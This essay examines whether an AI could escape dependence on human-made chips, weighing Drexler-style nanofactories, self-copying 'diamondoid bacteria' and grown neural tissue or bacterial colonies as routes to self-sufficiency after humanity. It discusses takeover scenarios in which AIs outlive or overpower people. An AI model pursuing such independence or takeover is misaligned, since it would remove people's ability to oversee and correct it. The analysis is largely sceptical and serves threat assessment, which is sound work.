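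The next machines would be stiff. The main authority on them is the engineer Eric Drexler, who worked out in *Nanosystems* (1992) what molecular machines could do if they could be built. The book relies on mechanosynthesis, which makes chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and keeping whatever sticks together, ribosomes to joining ready-made sets by hand, and mechanosynthesis to putting each brick exactly where the builder wants it. One design in this style is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Drexler also sketched a manipulator arm needing millions of atoms, but a later atom-by-atom design for a similar machine needed only 2,596.

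Drexler calculated that such machines could double in number every hour. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the machines could join up to build things as large as power plants. Designs exist for many of the parts, but nobody has combined those designs into a complete machine that an engineer could check.

Drexler modelled a computer made of diamond rods. Each rod's position stands for a 1 or a 0, and the rods carry out logic by blocking one another or letting one another slide. He chose rods because in 1992 their motion was easier to analyse than electric currents at that scale, not because he thought they were the best way to compute. In 1996 he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a form of reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. They estimated that it would produce 10,000 times less heat per operation, but on less cautious assumptions. Neither machine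 has been built.

### What algae prove

Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to take self-copying factories seriously, because the world is already full of them. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement describes algae as solar-powered factories about a micron wide. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain doubles in a little over two. Algal ribosomes can also make proteins unrelated to the alga's own functions if someone supplies the right genes.

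This is a very strong argument that a microscopic, self-copying, solar-powered factory is physically possible. An alga is one, and it has no engineers or suppliers. The supplement also describes how mechanical the inside of a cell is. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres, takes up to 200 steps a second, and the enzyme that supplies cells with much of their chemical energy contains a rotor.

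The argument is much weaker for computers. Algae mostly make more algae. No known organism makes anything like a chip, in which billions of components have to be in particular places with particular connections. The nearest thing in nature is a brain, but whether an AI could run on nerve cells is a separate question from whether algae could build it new hardware.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that biology only sets a lower bound on what is possible. Evolution has to proceed by small steps, each of them useful at the time. If an improvement needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five, so the improvement will almost never spread. Evolution's small steps are also why the nerve to a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck and back up, a detour of some fifteen feet. Engineers can redesign a whole system at once, and they have beaten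 biology many times. Aeroplanes carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

Aeroplanes and transistors outperform birds and neurons in some ways, but aeroplanes cannot reproduce as birds do. Engineers achieved this performance with furnaces, vacuum chambers and large factories, which nanotechnology would have to do without. Algae show that a machine can copy itself from simple materials, and transistors show that a machine can compute much faster than a cell, but neither does both, as the last stage of Yudkowsky's route requires.

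### Eighty doublings

Self-copying machines are attractive because they could multiply exponentially. Starting from one picogram (10^-12 grams), roughly the mass of a bacterium, they would reach a million tonnes (10^12 grams) after about 80 doublings, since this is a 10^24-fold increase and 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24. That would take 80 days at one doubling a day, or a little over three days at Drexler's rate of one an hour.

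Robert Freitas, who worked on medical and self-copying nanomachines, arrived at a roughly similar speed through a more detailed calculation. He calculated that micron-sized machines living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in under three days while consuming the biosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that this figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Freitas assumed that most of each machine's mass would be radiation shielding, because *Nanosystems* had assumed, too pessimistically, that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true minimum might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years.

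The doubling calculation leaves out sunlight. After 70 of the 80 days the machines together weigh only about 1,000 tonnes, but the last doubling has to add half a million tonnes in a single day. Plant matter stores roughly 20 kilojoules per gram, and sunlight averages around 200 watts per square metre over day and night. If the machines turned 5% of that energy into new material, a very good rate for algae, they would need about 12,000 square kilometres for the last day's growth, an area slightly larger than Qatar. Diamond machines as efficient as a solar panel, at 20%, would still need about 5,000 square kilometres, because making diamond from carbon dioxide takes more energy per gram than making plant matter. Machines that grow on top of one another block each other's light, so they can keep doubling only while they keep spreading out.

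They also need materials. Carbon is available from the air, but ordinary algae also need phosphorus and iron. Dry algae are about 1% phosphorus, so a million tonnes would contain about 10,000 tonnes of it. Machines made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen would avoid that problem, which is one reason Yudkowsky specifies these elements. Computers that needed metals or dopants would have the same problem.

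Copying errors would also slow growth, though tolerably. If half of all copies fail, the population grows by a factor of 1.5 in each round, and the same growth takes 136 rounds instead of 80. Copies that work but have changed are a subtler problem. A machine that spends part of its energy on making computer parts will copy itself more slowly than a defective one that has stopped making them, so over many generations the defective machines will tend to outnumber the others unless something removes them. Diamond-like machines might copy themselves so accurately that this would hardly matter, but that accuracy would have to be part of the design. The calculation also counts time only from the first working machine, so it leaves out the time needed to develop one.

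Even with all of this solved, a million tonnes of material would not help an AI that needs computers unless the machines could also make patterns like those on chips. Chips are hard to make because of the patterns on the silicon, not the amount of it. The quarterly wafer shipments that SEMI reported weigh only around 4,000 tonnes, at the usual thickness of about three-quarters of a millimetre.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

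Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In a 2001 article for Scientific American, Smalley raised two objections to the idea of a machine that builds things by holding atoms in its fingers. First, a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so the machine would need many fingers to control them all, and the fingers, also made of atoms, would not fit into the space. Second, an atom would bond to the fingers that picked it up and might not come off.

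Drexler answered in an open letter and then in an exchange with Smalley that Chemical & Engineering News published in 2003. He wrote that his designs had no such fingers. They would attach a reactive molecule firmly to a tool and press it against the right spot, and enzymes and ribosomes already show that molecular machines can steer reactions without gripping every atom. Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but argued that they work in water, and that water-based biology cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler replied that his factories would be dry, unlike enzymes in solution, and would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring the molecules together.

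Drexler was right that Smalley had attacked a machine Drexler had not proposed. But his answer to the second objection doesn't explain how to build the first dry molecular factory. Every general-purpose molecular factory that exists is wet, so the first dry one would have to be built with wet ones or by some other means. In Yudkowsky's route, the protein factory builds its dry successor, but his example does not say how. The exchange also leaves the sticking problem unsettled, since sticking depends on the particular tool, cargo and surface.

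### Ten months with diamond

Titotal looked at past attempts to do this. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" appears to have been coined by Yudkowsky in a September 2021 tweet, and a search of the scientific literature found nothing under that name. There was real research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, though. In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to show that tools could build diamond mechanically, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030, but they had much less money than they wanted.

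Almost all of the collaboration's members were theorists, and titotal found that every publication on its list was theoretical or computational. The work looked competent. One typical paper simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was stable, but two such tools would fuse if their tips met, and a tip that touched the hydrogen atoms on another tool would pull them off and become useless. Lowering the carbon pair onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms), so that step was easy. Pulling the tool away meant overcoming a barrier of about 5 electronvolts, and it took less energy for the carbon to come off with the tool. In simulations of the whole movement, a tip containing germanium failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a tip containing silicon failed every time.

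This is very close to what Smalley predicted, but it is not conclusive. In a later and more sophisticated simulation from the same programme, the germanium tool succeeded every time. Titotal found that result strange but did not claim the expertise to reject it.

One team, led by the University of Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, did experiments. As a critic in a 2004 debate, Moriarty had complained that he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck irreversibly to the microscope tip. Freitas persuaded him to try anyway, and the project began in 2008. "Diamond is a very, very difficult surface to work with," Moriarty told titotal. After ten months his team had only a few poorly resolved images. A blunted microscope tip can be resharpened on silicon with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface, but the team working on diamond had to move the tip to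 a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. Silicon is also much easier to prepare, since heating it to about 1,200°C produces large flat areas.

The team switched to silicon, where it achieved a form of mechanosynthesis, a switch made of atoms that the tip could flip mechanically. The team never placed a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond, and the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. Asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty said we are "a long, long, loooong way" from it. Researchers at IBM spelled out their company's initials in xenon atoms in 1990, but by 2023 nobody had used a microscope tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

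Other kinds of molecular machinery had done better. Titotal mentioned the work on molecular lifts, muscles and axles that won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and four-wheeled "nanocars" with a top speed of 300 nanometres an hour, which would take about eight years to cross a finger. The most promising work used DNA, which researchers can fold into boxes, spheres and simple robots. Titotal guessed that diamond-based factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all, and noted that enthusiasts had a poor record of predicting progress. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest. This history stops in 2023, so it may be out of date. Readers of the post pointed out that year that at least two private companies were still working on mechanosynthesis.

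Defenders of Drexler reply that diamond was never essential, and that *Nanosystems* used it chiefly as a deliberately difficult test case. If so, the failure in Nottingham mostly shows how difficult diamond is to build. Yudkowsky began to speak of "covalently bonded" machines instead of diamondoid ones, because people kept objecting that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice mechanically. (Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the strong kind that hold diamond together.) The change is reasonable, but much of the detailed analysis that drew Yudkowsky to nanotechnology as an example concerns machines as stiff as diamond. A factory made of something softer or less regular would need its own calculations.

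In a reply to titotal, Kokotajlo put the chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80%, and at 95% if any material will do. Titotal gave the diamond version 0 to 10%, because one unworkable step would make the whole process fail, but was more than 95% confident that something could exist that copies itself and is more impressive than bacteria. Kokotajlo's 95% was for a programmable factory dramatically more versatile than life, whereas titotal had no idea how far beyond bacteria the limit lay. Kokotajlo guessed there was a 50% chance that superintelligences would actually build some very powerful nanofactory-like thing, and only a 5% chance that they would build a diamond one. He and titotal also disagreed about how many years it would take, which depends mostly on how far intelligence can replace experiments.

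### From protein to diamond

Titotal asked what the first, protein-based factory would contribute. If two diamond tools stick together, it is hard to see why a wobbly biological machine would hold them apart better than a computer-controlled microscope. The blogger bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, explained why the chemistry makes this approach unlikely to work.

Yudkowsky suggested that enzymes for making diamond might be physically easy, and that evolution had missed them only because three things would have to go right at once. Bhauth called this very wrong, because adding carbon to diamond or removing it requires highly reactive intermediate molecules. Making those intermediates takes extreme conditions, which need a container far larger than a cell. Living things make bone from calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them.

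A reader trained in biochemistry objected that enzymes routinely join carbon to carbon, for example when they make fats. Bhauth replied that those enzymes rely on other chemical groups next to the reaction site, which stabilize the molecule partway through the reaction. In diamond, each carbon atom is bonded to four others. The fourth bond is especially hard to make because the usual method, forming a temporary double bond, doesn't work when the other three bonds cannot move. That leaves free radicals or something equally reactive. The reader conceded that this would be very hard but thought a few routes might be possible, and added that the bulk of the diamond would get in the enzyme's way.

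In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer this sort of difficulty in general terms. They argue that proteins already make wood and bone, so they could almost certainly make tiny actuators that handle individual atoms, and that evolution would have missed these because half an actuator is useless. They also defend arguing from designs that would probably fail, since engineers need only one that works. Freitas once designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum pressure vessel one micron across, that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per volume as a natural one. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that his exact design would not work and very likely that it is not the best, but they think some alternative could probably come close.

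Having many independent solutions is a good reason for optimism about a single problem, but Yudkowsky's route has several problems in a row, and each solution must fit the one before. A protein factory that makes bone-like material would complete its own stage but leave the AI without the stiff machinery that *Nanosystems* analyses. Bhauth's chemistry rules out the easy path that Yudkowsky proposed, though another path might exist if the second factory used a different strong material.

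Bhauth also disputes how much evolution has missed. Yudkowsky and Soares say the freely rotating wheel evolved only three times, and take this as a sign that simple designs can be out of evolution's reach. Bhauth lists other rotating molecular motors, including some that unwind or repair DNA, and thinks rotation is uncommon in proteins because back-and-forth motion is usually smaller and more useful. If that is right, there may be less room to improve on biology than the supplement suggests.

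### The quarrel over weak bonds

These writers have argued longest over a different claim, that flesh is weaker than diamond because something like static cling holds proteins together. Critics pointed out that covalent bonds hold the chain of every protein together. Weaker forces, mainly hydrogen bonds, only keep the chain folded, sometimes with help from covalent links between sulphur atoms.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the weakest link, as steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. According to the supplement, a carbon–carbon bond takes about half an attojoule (half of a billionth of a billionth of a joule) to break, while the forces that fold proteins are at least ten times weaker and possibly hundreds or thousands of times weaker. He admitted that bone fits this explanation less well. The bonds in bone mineral are individually about as strong as those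 in diamond, and bone is weaker mainly because its structure is less regular.

Bhauth thought that even this correction confused the strength of bonds with the strength of materials. The strength of a piece large enough to hold depends largely on cracks and how they spread, and engineers use fibres in a softer matrix for strength. Samples of diamond film 6 millimetres wide and a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at between 230 and 410 megapascals, and carbon fibre is stronger, cheaper and more reliable. Weight for weight, large diamonds are not necessarily stronger in tension than good wood. Defenders answered that nanotechnology could arrange diamond to stop cracks, as evolution has done with spider silk. One physicist on that side estimated that the result would outperform the best biological materials by less than a factor of ten, which is a real advantage but far below the ratio between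 the two kinds of bond.

Weak bonds are also useful. An enzyme can hold a molecule in place and then release it because it does not bind the molecule too tightly. The simulated diamond tools kept failing at the release step.

Readers of bhauth's post asked why strength matters at all. It matters for a weapon, such as the machines Yudkowsky and Soares imagine cutting through living cells as a lawnmower cuts through grass. It also matters for the speed and precision of moving parts, including the rods of Drexler's computer, because stiff parts wobble less under the constant jostling of molecules. But an AI could take over a forest's supply of sunlight with quite flimsy machines, and silicon chips don't need to cut anything to compute.

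### Making the computer

Another reader said the claim that most needed evidence was that nanotechnology or biotechnology could produce something like today's chips without giant supply chains or long, expensive experiments. None of the disputes about diamond directly address this claim.

Physics does not seem to forbid it. In a 1959 lecture that Yudkowsky and Soares admire, Richard Feynman estimated that 100 atoms could store one bit, and noted that DNA uses about 50. At 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world (about 10^15 bits, by his estimate) would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch across. A 2-terabyte memory card today holds a 57th as much in a larger space, and is about 6,000 times less dense by the If Anyone Builds It supplement's figures. Cells have stored information for billions of years at a higher density than our best factories can achieve.

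Feynman's figure also implies that a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take up about 16 billionths of a gram of carbon, the mass of some 16,000 bacteria. A machine with the mass of one bacterium, about a picogram, could hold only about 60 megabytes even if it consisted entirely of memory. So the diamondoid bacteria in Yudkowsky's story could not each carry an AI of that size. Thousands of them would have to either store parts of the AI and exchange data fast enough for it to think, or build a larger computer together.

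Feynman's argument from DNA covers only storage, which is easier than computation. An AI also needs its stored numbers multiplied and added at enormous rates, which requires supplying power and removing heat. Drexler's rods and the later reversible design are meant to show that molecular machines could compute efficiently, but both assume a factory that can already place atoms wherever the design requires. Yudkowsky instead proposes that altered algae build the computing material. Algae already exist, but he has not said what kind of computer they would make. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a technology can be possible in principle and still be beyond the first AIs smarter than people. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would manage it, because they regard the remaining work as mostly a matter of thinking.

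## Could an AI grow its computers from living cells?

An animal's brain is a computer that assembles itself from food and oxygen, without a chip factory. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, discussed this in 2025 in the comments under his essay *Foom & Doom 1*. He wrote that since brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computing devices that assemble themselves, in vats tended by robots, from widely available materials such as plants and oxygen.

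Byrnes made the remark in parentheses, in a comment arguing that an AI could outlive humanity by scavenging the chips people left behind. He was assuming for the sake of argument that the AI had no exotic nanotechnology. The essay doesn't mention vats. It guesses that an AI as capable as a person will need only about one gaming graphics card, so the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such AIs. Byrnes adds that whether AIs could survive without people "isn't much of a crux" for his fear of AI.

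The remark still deserves attention because it is the shortest argument that an AI could do without lithography, and at least one company now sells small computing devices made of neurons. It combines two inferences. The first, that a grown computer can be as good as a brain, is hard to deny. The second, which Byrnes leaves implicit, is that an AI could build such a computer and move onto it.

### What a brain proves

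A cow makes a brain from grass, water and air, so the raw materials are clearly available. Brains are also clearly efficient. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, cite an estimate that the human brain uses 10 to 20 watts and performs about a billion billion operations a second. They warn against comparing these figures with a chip's, because neurons do not do arithmetic and nobody knows exactly how they compute. But people use their brains to reason, plan and run chip factories, which is enough for Byrnes's argument.

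Neurons form a working computer in the brain, but it is less certain that they could do so in a vat. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) describes the human brain as the only known large network of living neurons capable of robust, lifelong learning. Every human brain has grown inside a body that supplied it with blood, warmth and protection from infection, so a vat that did the same would be a kind of artificial animal.

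To move onto such a device, an AI would have to grow the tissue according to a design and keep it alive. It would also need a way to put a trained mind into the tissue, get answers out at a useful speed, and replace cells that die.

### Growing tissue to a design

The CL1, made by the Australian company Cortical Labs, keeps human neurons alive on a chip whose electrodes stimulate the cells and record their electrical pulses (spikes). *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) reports about 800,000 neurons on an eight-square-millimetre array of 64 electrodes, 60 of them available to users. Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work for Cortical Labs, put at most 200,000 neurons on each chip. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 100,000 times the larger figure.

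Their method takes about three months. Stem cells need 30 to 40 days to become young neurons, which the team freezes until it needs them. After thawing, the neurons settle on a chip coated with laminin, a human protein, and mature there for another 60 days. Some cultures sit on a layer of astrocytes, the cells that support neurons in the brain. The liquid around them includes a growth factor, vitamin C and antibiotics, and an incubator keeps the cultures at 37°C.

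The current method needs far more than plants and oxygen. It depends on the biotechnology industry for laminin and growth factors, although cells in an animal make their own, so a better method might not need a supplier for them. It also depends on chipmaking, since the electrodes sit on a manufactured chip and ordinary computers run the experiment. An electrode array is far simpler than a processor, but an AI that relied on devices like the CL1 would still need somebody to make the arrays.

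The team also had only loose control over the design. It chose the kinds of neuron, in some cultures an equal mix from two brain regions, and which electrodes would carry input and output, but the neurons wired themselves together. Neurons also wire themselves together in brain organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. According to *Old enough to be a model?*, organoids grown by the same method end up with similar mixtures of cell types. That is encouraging for mass production, but it doesn't mean their neurons are wired the same way. Most methods also yield cells that resemble those in the cortex of a second-trimester fetus, though *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology* reports that with long enough culture, the electrical activity comes to resemble that of a fetus or a newborn.

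An AI might not need a new design. It could copy the way the human brain develops, which has worked billions of times, and change only the brain's size. Laboratories can start that development but cannot yet complete it outside a body.

### Keeping it alive

Organoids stop developing normally partly because they run short of oxygen. They have no blood supply, and oxygen diffuses only a fraction of a millimetre into living tissue, so the middle of a large organoid dies. *Human 3D brain organoids* describes several remedies, including adding oxygen to the incubator and growing the organoids in spinning containers, but the tissue still matured only to about the middle of gestation. Organoids sliced at 45 days had less cell death and came to resemble the cortex of a third-trimester fetus. But slicing works by keeping the tissue thin, so a whole brain in a vat would need something like blood vessels.

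Survival times are less discouraging. *Navigating Brain Organoid Maturation* says researchers can keep organoids for several months to several years, and describes forebrain tissue that lived for 20 months. That is about a quarter to a third of the five to seven years that AI Impacts estimated a GPU lasts.

The routine work of keeping neurons alive looks easy to automate. During the CL1 cultures' two months of maturation, the team replaced half of the liquid three times a week. During the experiments, people changed it by hand every day for most cultures, but a pump built into the device changed it for one group. If robots could do the rest of an AI's industrial work, they could surely do this too.

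Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts each. At 800,000 neurons to a unit, supporting as many neurons as a human brain would take about 2.4 megawatts, at least 100,000 times what the brain itself uses. Nearly all of that power goes to the equipment around the cells, and one pump or heater could serve much more tissue, so a larger device could use less power per neuron. Still, nobody has yet built a device that matches the brain's efficiency.

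Most neurons in the human cortex last a lifetime, so tissue in good enough conditions would last decades longer than any chip. Tissue in a dish does not get those conditions, and neurons do not divide to replace those that die. The CL1 recipe even includes a drug that stops the remaining cells from multiplying. A laboratory can thaw a new batch, provided that at least 90% of its cells have survived freezing, but the new culture will have none of what the old one learned.

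### Teaching the tissue

An AI on a chip consists largely of parameters, which are numbers set by training, and copying them to another chip takes minutes. There is no comparable way to copy them into a brain, and a brain could not grow with them already in place, because the genome is too small to hold them. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes, and a model with a trillion one-byte parameters is about 1,300 times larger. Human evolution didn't require storing so much in DNA, because a genome only has to specify a brain that can learn. Byrnes argues from the genome's small size that the algorithm behind human intelligence must be fairly simple.

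The other way to put information in is through the electrodes. A CL1 with 200,000 neurons and 60 usable electrodes has more than 3,000 neurons per electrode, and each neuron may have thousands of connections. Zhou and colleagues call translating digital information into signals the cells can use "profoundly difficult", and their experiment supports this.

They connected 26 cultures to a simple game in which an animal looks for food on a six-by-six grid. The game gave each culture a single signal, electrical pulses to one region of the chip, whose frequency depended on whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or either to the right or behind. The computer then counted spikes in three other regions, one each for turning left, turning right and moving forward, and made the move whose region was most active compared with its normal level. The culture received regular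 bursts of pulses after a good move and random ones after any other move. The experimenters kept the settings fixed during each trial, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

The team tried about 1,300 combinations of settings over 4,000 hours, and 12 led to consistent learning. In the best 1% of trials, the culture's move matched the signal 39% of the time in the first round and 53% in the fifth, when guessing would give 33%. In the best 10%, it rose from 35% to 42%. Because the team picked these groups by their scores, luck probably explains some of the gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the best settings also produced learning in other cultures in other sessions, and a dish of liquid without cells did far worse than chance.

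Cultures also beat a small conventional learning program over the same number of moves, by 18% in one version of the game and 25% in another. The program needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. This supports the common view that neurons learn from little data. It is weak evidence that cultures would make useful computers, though, because the program can play a thousand short rounds in less time than a culture takes to play one. With enough practice, the program reached about three-quarters of the maximum score.

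Other groups have taught neurons other tasks. Cortical Labs had earlier taught some 800,000 neurons to play a game like Pong within minutes, according to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025). The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes still older cultures that learned to hold a simulated aircraft steady. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues used mouse organoids to balance a pole on a moving virtual cart. The success rate was 4.5% with random training and 46% with coaching that adapted to the organoid's performance, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026). Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* reports that the peppercorn-sized organoids did not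 keep the skill for long.

Some "organoid computing" does not require the tissue to learn. *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (2026) uses neurons from mouse stem cells as a reservoir, an untrained network that turns an input into a complicated pattern of activity. An ordinary program learns to interpret the pattern. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* also focuses on getting signals in and out, and cautions that its experiment was not a direct test of learning. An AI that used neurons this way would still need a conventional computer for the part that learns.

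If an AI could not load itself into the tissue, it could raise a new mind there, as people do with children. This fits Byrnes's view of intelligence better than today's language models. He describes the human cortex as a learning algorithm that starts from a random state, and he expects future AIs to work the same way. He guesses that such an AI, running on chips, might go from "birth" to adult human level in a couple of weeks, at least a hundred times faster than a person. In tissue it would presumably take about twenty years, as it does in people.

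The result would also be a different mind from the AI that raised it. An AI that wants a particular goal pursued after humanity is gone would have to make sure that its successor shared that goal, even though it could neither copy itself into living cells nor read them in detail. Human researchers face the same difficulty with AI, and an AI with a working supply of chips would have little reason to take on that problem.

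### Slow answers and few copies

Reading information from neurons is easier than putting it in, but slow by the standards of chips. *Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing* explains that researchers usually count how many spikes a neuron produces over some period. If the spikes arrive at random, a count of 100 is uncertain by about 10, so a neuron firing ten times a second would need ten seconds to convey a number to within 10%. Pooling many neurons shortens the wait, and brains use better codes than simple counting. In the grid game, all the best settings gave the culture two to four seconds per move, followed by feedback that lasted twice as long.

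The human brain manages with slow channels such as eyes and a voice, so an AI that only needed to think at human speed could too. Byrnes lists several reasons why future AIs could surpass people: more neurons, greater speed, better motivation, and the ability to clone themselves, merge what the clones have learned and exchange information quickly. A vat could hold more neurons than a skull, but an AI in living tissue would lose the speed, the cloning, the merging and the fast communication unless it also invented a way to read and write individual connections.

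Cloning matters most for independence, because Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires a population that can keep making copies of itself. A population of grown minds could do that, as humans do, but it would take decades. The grown brain that Byrnes describes is therefore best understood as a slow backup. An AI that had already survived on scavenged or newly made chips could use that time to learn to grow better brains, but an AI whose chips were failing could not count on finishing a generation of brains before the chips gave out.

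### A colony that thinks

Cotra's bacteria-like machines would avoid the long childhood, because each would inherit its part of the AI when it copied itself. She gives no figures for how much such a machine could store or how fast it could think, but the genome of a real bacterium, *E. coli*, gives a rough idea of the storage. It has about 4.6 million base pairs. Each has four possible values and so stores two bits, which makes 9.2 million bits, or 1.15 megabytes, for the whole genome. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would fill about 870,000 genomes. Even an AI that took up just the 24 gigabytes of memory on a gaming card would fill about 21,000.

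Like an AI stored in Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria, this one would have to be spread over a colony. A colony of 870,000 bacteria, packed together, would be a speck about a tenth of a millimetre across. More would be needed in practice, because an *E. coli* genome is already full of the genes that keep the cell alive. If each cell could carry an extra tenth of its genome's length, the AI would need 8.7 million cells, which would still form a barely visible dot. The storage would be reliable, since *E. coli* makes fewer than one error per few hundred copies of its genome. The main threat to the data would be defective cells outbreeding the rest, as with other self-copying machines.

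Thinking is harder than storing, because the members have to exchange results. Rough times for the relevant events are as follows.

| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A transistor in a processor switches | Less than a billionth of a second |
| A neuron fires | About a thousandth of a second |
| *E. coli* changes how it swims after sensing a chemical | A few tenths of a second |
| A small molecule diffuses across a tenth of a millimetre | Several seconds |
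| *E. coli* switches on a gene and accumulates the protein | Several minutes |
| An artificial gene circuit put into *E. coli* in 2000 completes one cycle | About two and a half hours |

The swimming response is quick because the proteins that carry the signal are already in place. A response that requires a gene to switch on is far slower. It might take five minutes, during which a processor running at a billion cycles a second completes 300 billion cycles.

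Reading the stored model would be a bottleneck even if communication were instant. The molecule that reads bacterial genes moves along the DNA at around 50 letters a second, so it would take more than a day to read the whole genome. A bacterium has a few thousand of these molecules, and 2,000 of them sharing the work would finish in about 46 seconds. A language model that uses all its parameters for each fragment of a word could then produce at most one fragment every 46 seconds, before counting the time for arithmetic. The same model on data-centre chips produces tens of fragments a second.

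Slow computers could still be useful in Cotra's scenario, because they come late, when the AIs are in no hurry, and there could be a great many of them. A litre of dense bacterial culture contains about a trillion cells. At 8.7 million cells per copy, that is enough to store more than 100,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

Judging by bacteria, a reasonable number of machines of this size could hold an AI's data and copy it accurately within hours. That is not evidence that a cell can multiply the stored numbers together and pass the results to the right neighbours, and the gene circuits biologists have built so far are simple switches, clocks and logic gates. To compute as fast as a chip, a colony would need molecular computing parts like Drexler's diamond rods in every cell, which nobody has built.

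## Can intelligence replace years of experiments?

Neither nanotechnology nor living tissue can yet run an advanced AI, so an AI that wanted to stop relying on silicon chips would first have to invent a new kind of computer. A superintelligence could presumably do the thinking very fast, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and molecules to react. How long either route would take therefore depends on how many times the AI would have to build something, see what went wrong and try again.

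Forecasts of how long this would take range from a year or two to several decades. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, quotes Cotra as expecting that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology a year or two after taking over research. In her debate with Lee, Cotra imagines superintelligences in a data centre directing people and robots through biological experiments. Lee thinks enough smart AIs would probably work something out, but that they might need a new way of making things that would take decades to develop. Neither estimates how many experiments would be needed. According to Epoch AI, hardly anyone has estimated how hard such technologies would be to develop, even for very capable AIs, because forecasters have focused on how capable AIs will be.

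### Learning more from less

Yudkowsky's case for speed starts from the claim that people waste most of the information in what they observe. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, a human civilisation in which Einsteins are common receives about four million bits of data from flickering stars. Its scientists work out that the bits are a picture of another universe and infer that universe's physics from later pictures. They then outwit the less intelligent beings who sent the pictures, persuading one of them to mix some vials, which produce nanomachines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who think that much faster.

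Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam as an apple fell would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Within that limit, though, twenty well-chosen bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones. The MIRI essay uses the same limit to argue that minds much smarter than ours would need much less evidence.

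Titotal disputed the webcam example. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each billions of times harder. No ordinary video could show that attraction. To measure gravitational attraction between objects, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. Titotal also invited readers to deduce general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated without any theory of gravity.

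Titotal conceded that no real AI would be so short of information, and one with internet access could look up general relativity. Part of the objection survives, because data help only if they bear on the question. The humans in Yudkowsky's story also get their nanomachines from the first set of vials, which assumes the point in dispute.

### The protein precedent

Yudkowsky's best evidence that sceptics underrate intelligence is protein folding. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He thought this was the least likely step of his own route, so he claimed only that a superintelligence could handle proteins specially chosen because they fold predictably. AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general, though it was nowhere near a superintelligence. He evidently tells this story in the first reply to *Making Nanobots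 isn’t a one-shot process*, an online post arguing that self-copying machines would need new experiments. He adds that the post's kind of reasoning would have led people in 2008 to dismiss AlphaFold as wishful thinking.

AlphaFold 2's success shows that a complicated molecular problem isn't necessarily hopeless. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and published over half a century. It made those experiments much more useful, but it still depended on them.

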